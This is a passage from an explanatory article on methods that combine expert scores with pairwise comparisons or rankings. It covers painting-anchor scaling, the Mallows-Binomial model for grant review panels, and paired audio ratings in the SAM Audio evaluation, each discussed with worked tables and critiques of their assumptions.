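Here σ is the same S-shaped curve used to train reward models, and a and b are the values that best fit the anchors. Suppose that anchors with scores of 2, 3 and 4 have ratings of −1, 0 and 1. Then a is 1.1 and b is 0. A painting that wins often enough to reach a rating of 2 gets a score of 4.6, although no anchor scored above 4.

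To check the result, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with Davidson's model instead of Elo, then ran both methods again without holding the anchors fixed. The table compares the scores from the two methods.

| Elo compared with Davidson | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Average difference in score | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Groups with no significant difference in the spread of scores | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

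Without the anchors, the two methods still produced almost exactly the same ranking of the paintings, but their scores differed more.

The close match with anchors doesn't prove that the scores are right, because both methods used the same comparisons and the same anchors. A stronger test would hold back some of the agreed scores and check whether the method could predict them. Some anchors must also reflect only approximate agreement, because on average all five experts gave the same score to fewer than three of the 50 paintings in a group. Each category had its own panel, so a 4 for a landscape equals a 4 for a figure painting only if the two panels had similar standards.

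The difference between order and scale also matters for LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to score paintings using only its own judgments. They compared its scores with the combined expert scores, which averaged 2.95.

| Training | Rank correlation with the experts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.48 |
| On the majority result of repeated comparisons | 0.63 | 4.27 |
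| On scores calculated from comparisons | 0.71 | 2.84 |

Training on the results of comparisons improved the order but left the scores much too high. Training on calculated scores seems to have fixed both the order and the scores, but the calculated scores weren't anchored to human ratings. The formula spread the model's ranking over the scale, giving the lowest-ranked painting in the training set about 1.2 and the highest about 4.8. It would have done the same if all the paintings had been terrible. The average was close to the experts' partly because Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen a mixture of good, medium and poor paintings for the test.

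### A model for grant panels

PPAINT takes its scale from a few trusted scores and its order mostly from comparisons. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, use every score and ranking to estimate scale and order together. They designed their model, Mallows-Binomial, for panels that decide which research proposals to fund.

The model gives each proposal a quality, p, between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If scores run from 0 (best) to M (worst), the probability that a judge gives a score of x is

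P(score = x) = (M choose x) × pˣ × (1 − p)^(M − x)

This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the probability of x heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected score is M × p. The second part of the model gives the probability of a judge's ranking:

P(ranking) = e^(−θd) / ψ

Here d is the number of pairs that the judge puts in the opposite order from the panel's consensus ranking, and θ (theta) measures how strongly the judges agree on that ranking. ψ (psi) is the sum of e^(−θd) over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When θ is 0, every ranking is equally likely, so with three proposals a judge has a 17% chance of giving exactly the consensus ranking. That chance rises to 49% when θ is 1 and 76% when θ is 2.

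The consensus ranking must follow the order of the p values, which links the two parts. The probability of a judge's scores and ranking together is the product of their separate probabilities, and the program searches for the values of p and θ that make the whole panel's data most probable.

Separate numbers for quality and consensus are useful because a panel can agree completely on the order of several bad proposals, or like them all but disagree on the order. However, θ describes only agreement between rankings. The model has no term for a judge's harshness, so harsh scores count as noise.

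### How a ranking breaks a tie

Suppose three judges score three proposals from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) and then rank them. The numbers are invented.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | A B C |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | B A C |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | A B C |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 | |

The average scores don't distinguish A from B. The judges reversed one pair in total if the consensus ranking is A B C, and two if it is B A C. The best-fitting θ is about 1.8, and at that value each additional reversal makes the rankings about six times less probable, so the model puts A first. But it estimates p as 0.17 for both A and B, so the funder can see that they are practically equal. This is helpful because A's lead depends on a single judge.

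Rankings can also overrule scores. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, give an example with 16 judges, on the same scale:

| Judges | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Seven | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 1 3 |

Proposal 2 has the better average score, 0.44 compared with 0.81 for Proposal 1, but the model ranks Proposal 1 first and assigns both the same quality. It does so because the scores favor Proposal 2 by a likelihood factor of only about 3, while the rankings favor Proposal 1 by a factor of more than a million.

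That balance depends on the scale. If the judges had scored from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 4, with every score multiplied by 10, the scores would favor Proposal 2 by a factor of about 50,000 instead of 3. Under the binomial distribution, scores on a finer scale count as more precise, but a judge who writes 10 out of 40 may be no surer than one who writes 1 out of 4. The rankings would still outweigh the scores in this example, but in a closer case the choice of scale could determine which proposal gets the money.

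### What the rankings changed

Pearce and Erosheva applied the model to a panel that the American Institute of Biological Sciences ran in 2020. Nine judges discussed 18 proposals and scored them from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. Seven of the judges then privately ranked their favorites, usually their top six, without ties. The table shows the model's estimates for the leading proposals, converted back to the panel's scale.

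| Place | Proposal | Estimated score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.9 | 2.5 to 3.2 |

Proposals 7 and 14 were clearly the best two, but close to each other. If there was money for six, Pearce and Erosheva would fund the first four and choose two more from Proposals 10, 13 and 15, perhaps by lottery. Further down, Proposal 9 had a slightly better average score than Proposal 5 but did worse in the rankings. The model estimated the same quality for both and ranked Proposal 5 ahead.

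Judges' rankings didn't always match their own scores. Ranking a top six out of 18 proposals sets the order of 87 pairs. Not counting pairs with equal scores, the median judge ranked 5 pairs in the opposite order to their scores, and the least consistent judge did so for 22. Some judges may have changed their minds, since they ranked the proposals after the panel had discussed every one.

In a second panel from the same year, with 12 reviewers and 28 proposals, adding rankings to the scores barely changed the quality estimates, breaking two ties and moving one proposal down a few places. But it made first place seem much less certain. In resampled versions of the data, Proposal 17 came first 99.7% of the time with scores alone, but only 57.6% of the time with scores and rankings. The lower figure seems more reasonable, because Proposal 17 led the next two proposals by only 0.04 points on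 the five-point scale. If the funder could afford three proposals, though, the same three would almost always win.

The rankings may also have added less information than the model assumes. The model treats each judge's scores and ranking as independent once the proposals' true quality is known, but according to Gallo and colleagues, reviewers could see the panel's average scores when they ranked the proposals. A reviewer who followed those averages was partly repeating the scores, and the model would count the same evidence twice.

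Another weakness is that the ranking part of the model uses only the order of the p values. Reversing two nearly equal neighbours in the consensus ranking counts as much as reversing two neighbours that are far apart. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, fix this by replacing that part with a version of Plackett-Luce. The probability that a judge ranks A above B becomes

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(p_B − p_A)))

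If θ is 10, the better of two proposals has a 73% chance of ranking higher when their quality differs by 0.1, and a 95% chance when it differs by 0.3. The new model also accepts pairwise comparisons and rankings of different sets. It can divide judges into groups with different preferences, but three judges provide too little data to find such groups reliably.

### Scoring two audio clips, then choosing one

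Both methods above use a statistical model to combine scores and preferences. In *SAM Audio*, Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025) instead collect the two together and report them side by side. SAM Audio is an AI model from Meta that extracts a chosen sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. Raters hear the original recording and the clips that two models extracted from it. They answer questions about missing, distorted and unwanted sounds, give each clip an overall score from 1 to 5, and then say which clip they prefer.

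The paper is inconsistent about the last step. According to its description of the design, raters always state a preference, because if they were asked only after a tie, they might avoid ties to skip the extra question. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. But according to the instructions given to raters, the question follows only when the scores are equal, and raters can answer "Can't decide", so it is unclear whether the results come from a forced choice.

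Shi and colleagues report that asking for a preference improved agreement between raters, measured with Gwet's AC2, but they don't give the figures. Asking for a preference also increased the average difference between the two clips' scores by about 0.15 points. They regard this as greater sensitivity, but a larger difference helps only if the noise doesn't grow by as much. Raters who know they will have to choose may exaggerate small differences to make their scores fit their choice.

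The figures for precision and time use different baselines. Scoring two clips side by side made the confidence intervals for differences between models up to 20% narrower than scoring one clip at a time. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, a 20% reduction means that the same precision would take about 36% fewer judgments. Shi and colleagues put the reduction in judgments at about 30%. The full procedure took about two minutes per item, twice as long as asking only for a preference. A team that only wants to know which model is better could collect twice as many preferences in the same time, which would make its intervals about 29% narrower.

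As in Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, a clip gets a lower score next to a better one. Shi and colleagues therefore give more weight to win rates and score differences than to average scores. In their study, every rival model's clips appeared next to SAM Audio's. When the task was to isolate one speaker, SAM Audio averaged 4.15 and its closest rival, AudioShake, averaged 3.51, but AudioShake might have scored higher next to a weaker model or on its own. A developer can't tell directly from these averages whether a model is good enough to release.

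### When scores and rankings measure different things

The three methods make different assumptions:

| Method | Source of the order | Source of the scale | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPAINT | Comparisons, with a slight pull from the anchors | A few scores that experts agreed on | The anchors' scores are right, and comparisons measure the same quality |
| Mallows-Binomial | Rankings and scores | All the scores | One true quality explains both, and the judges share the same standards |
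| SAM Audio | Preferences and score differences, reported separately | Each clip's score | Raters score the two clips in a pair by the same standard |

The first two methods can therefore mislead if scores and rankings measure different things. For example, the three experts from the start gave C a higher average accuracy score than B (4.0 compared with 3.7), but two of them ranked B above C overall, perhaps because B was also clearer. If we fit the Mallows-Binomial model to their accuracy scores and overall rankings, it puts B above C and estimates the accuracy of both at 3.8. The model treats the conflict as noise and averages it out, so its results don't show that C is more accurate, or that the experts may have preferred B for a reason other than accuracy.

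Using overall scores with overall rankings avoids this mistake, but the two may still differ. Gallo and colleagues explain that people sometimes rank one thing above another despite giving it a lower score, because they scored each against a different standard. A reviewer might give a cautious proposal a high score because it does what such proposals should do, and an ambitious one a lower score because its plan has gaps. If she has to choose, she may still prefer to fund the ambitious one. They also cite evidence that reviewers' scores follow the weaknesses they list more closely than the strengths. They suggest that ranking could give strengths more weight, but haven't tested this.

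If so, a combined estimate mixes two opinions in proportions that depend on technical details, such as the number of points on the scale. SAM Audio avoids this by reporting scores and wins separately, but someone still has to decide what to do when a model has higher scores but fewer wins.

Researchers can test whether scores and preferences measure the same thing by having experts repeat some of their judgments. In PPAINT, experts who saw the same pair again gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. If an expert's scores match her preferences much less often than her repeated preferences match each other, noise in her preferences can't explain the whole gap. Her scores may also be noisy, so she would need to repeat some of those too, and tied scores need separate treatment. If a clear gap remains after accounting for noise and ties, researchers should keep the scores and preferences separate.
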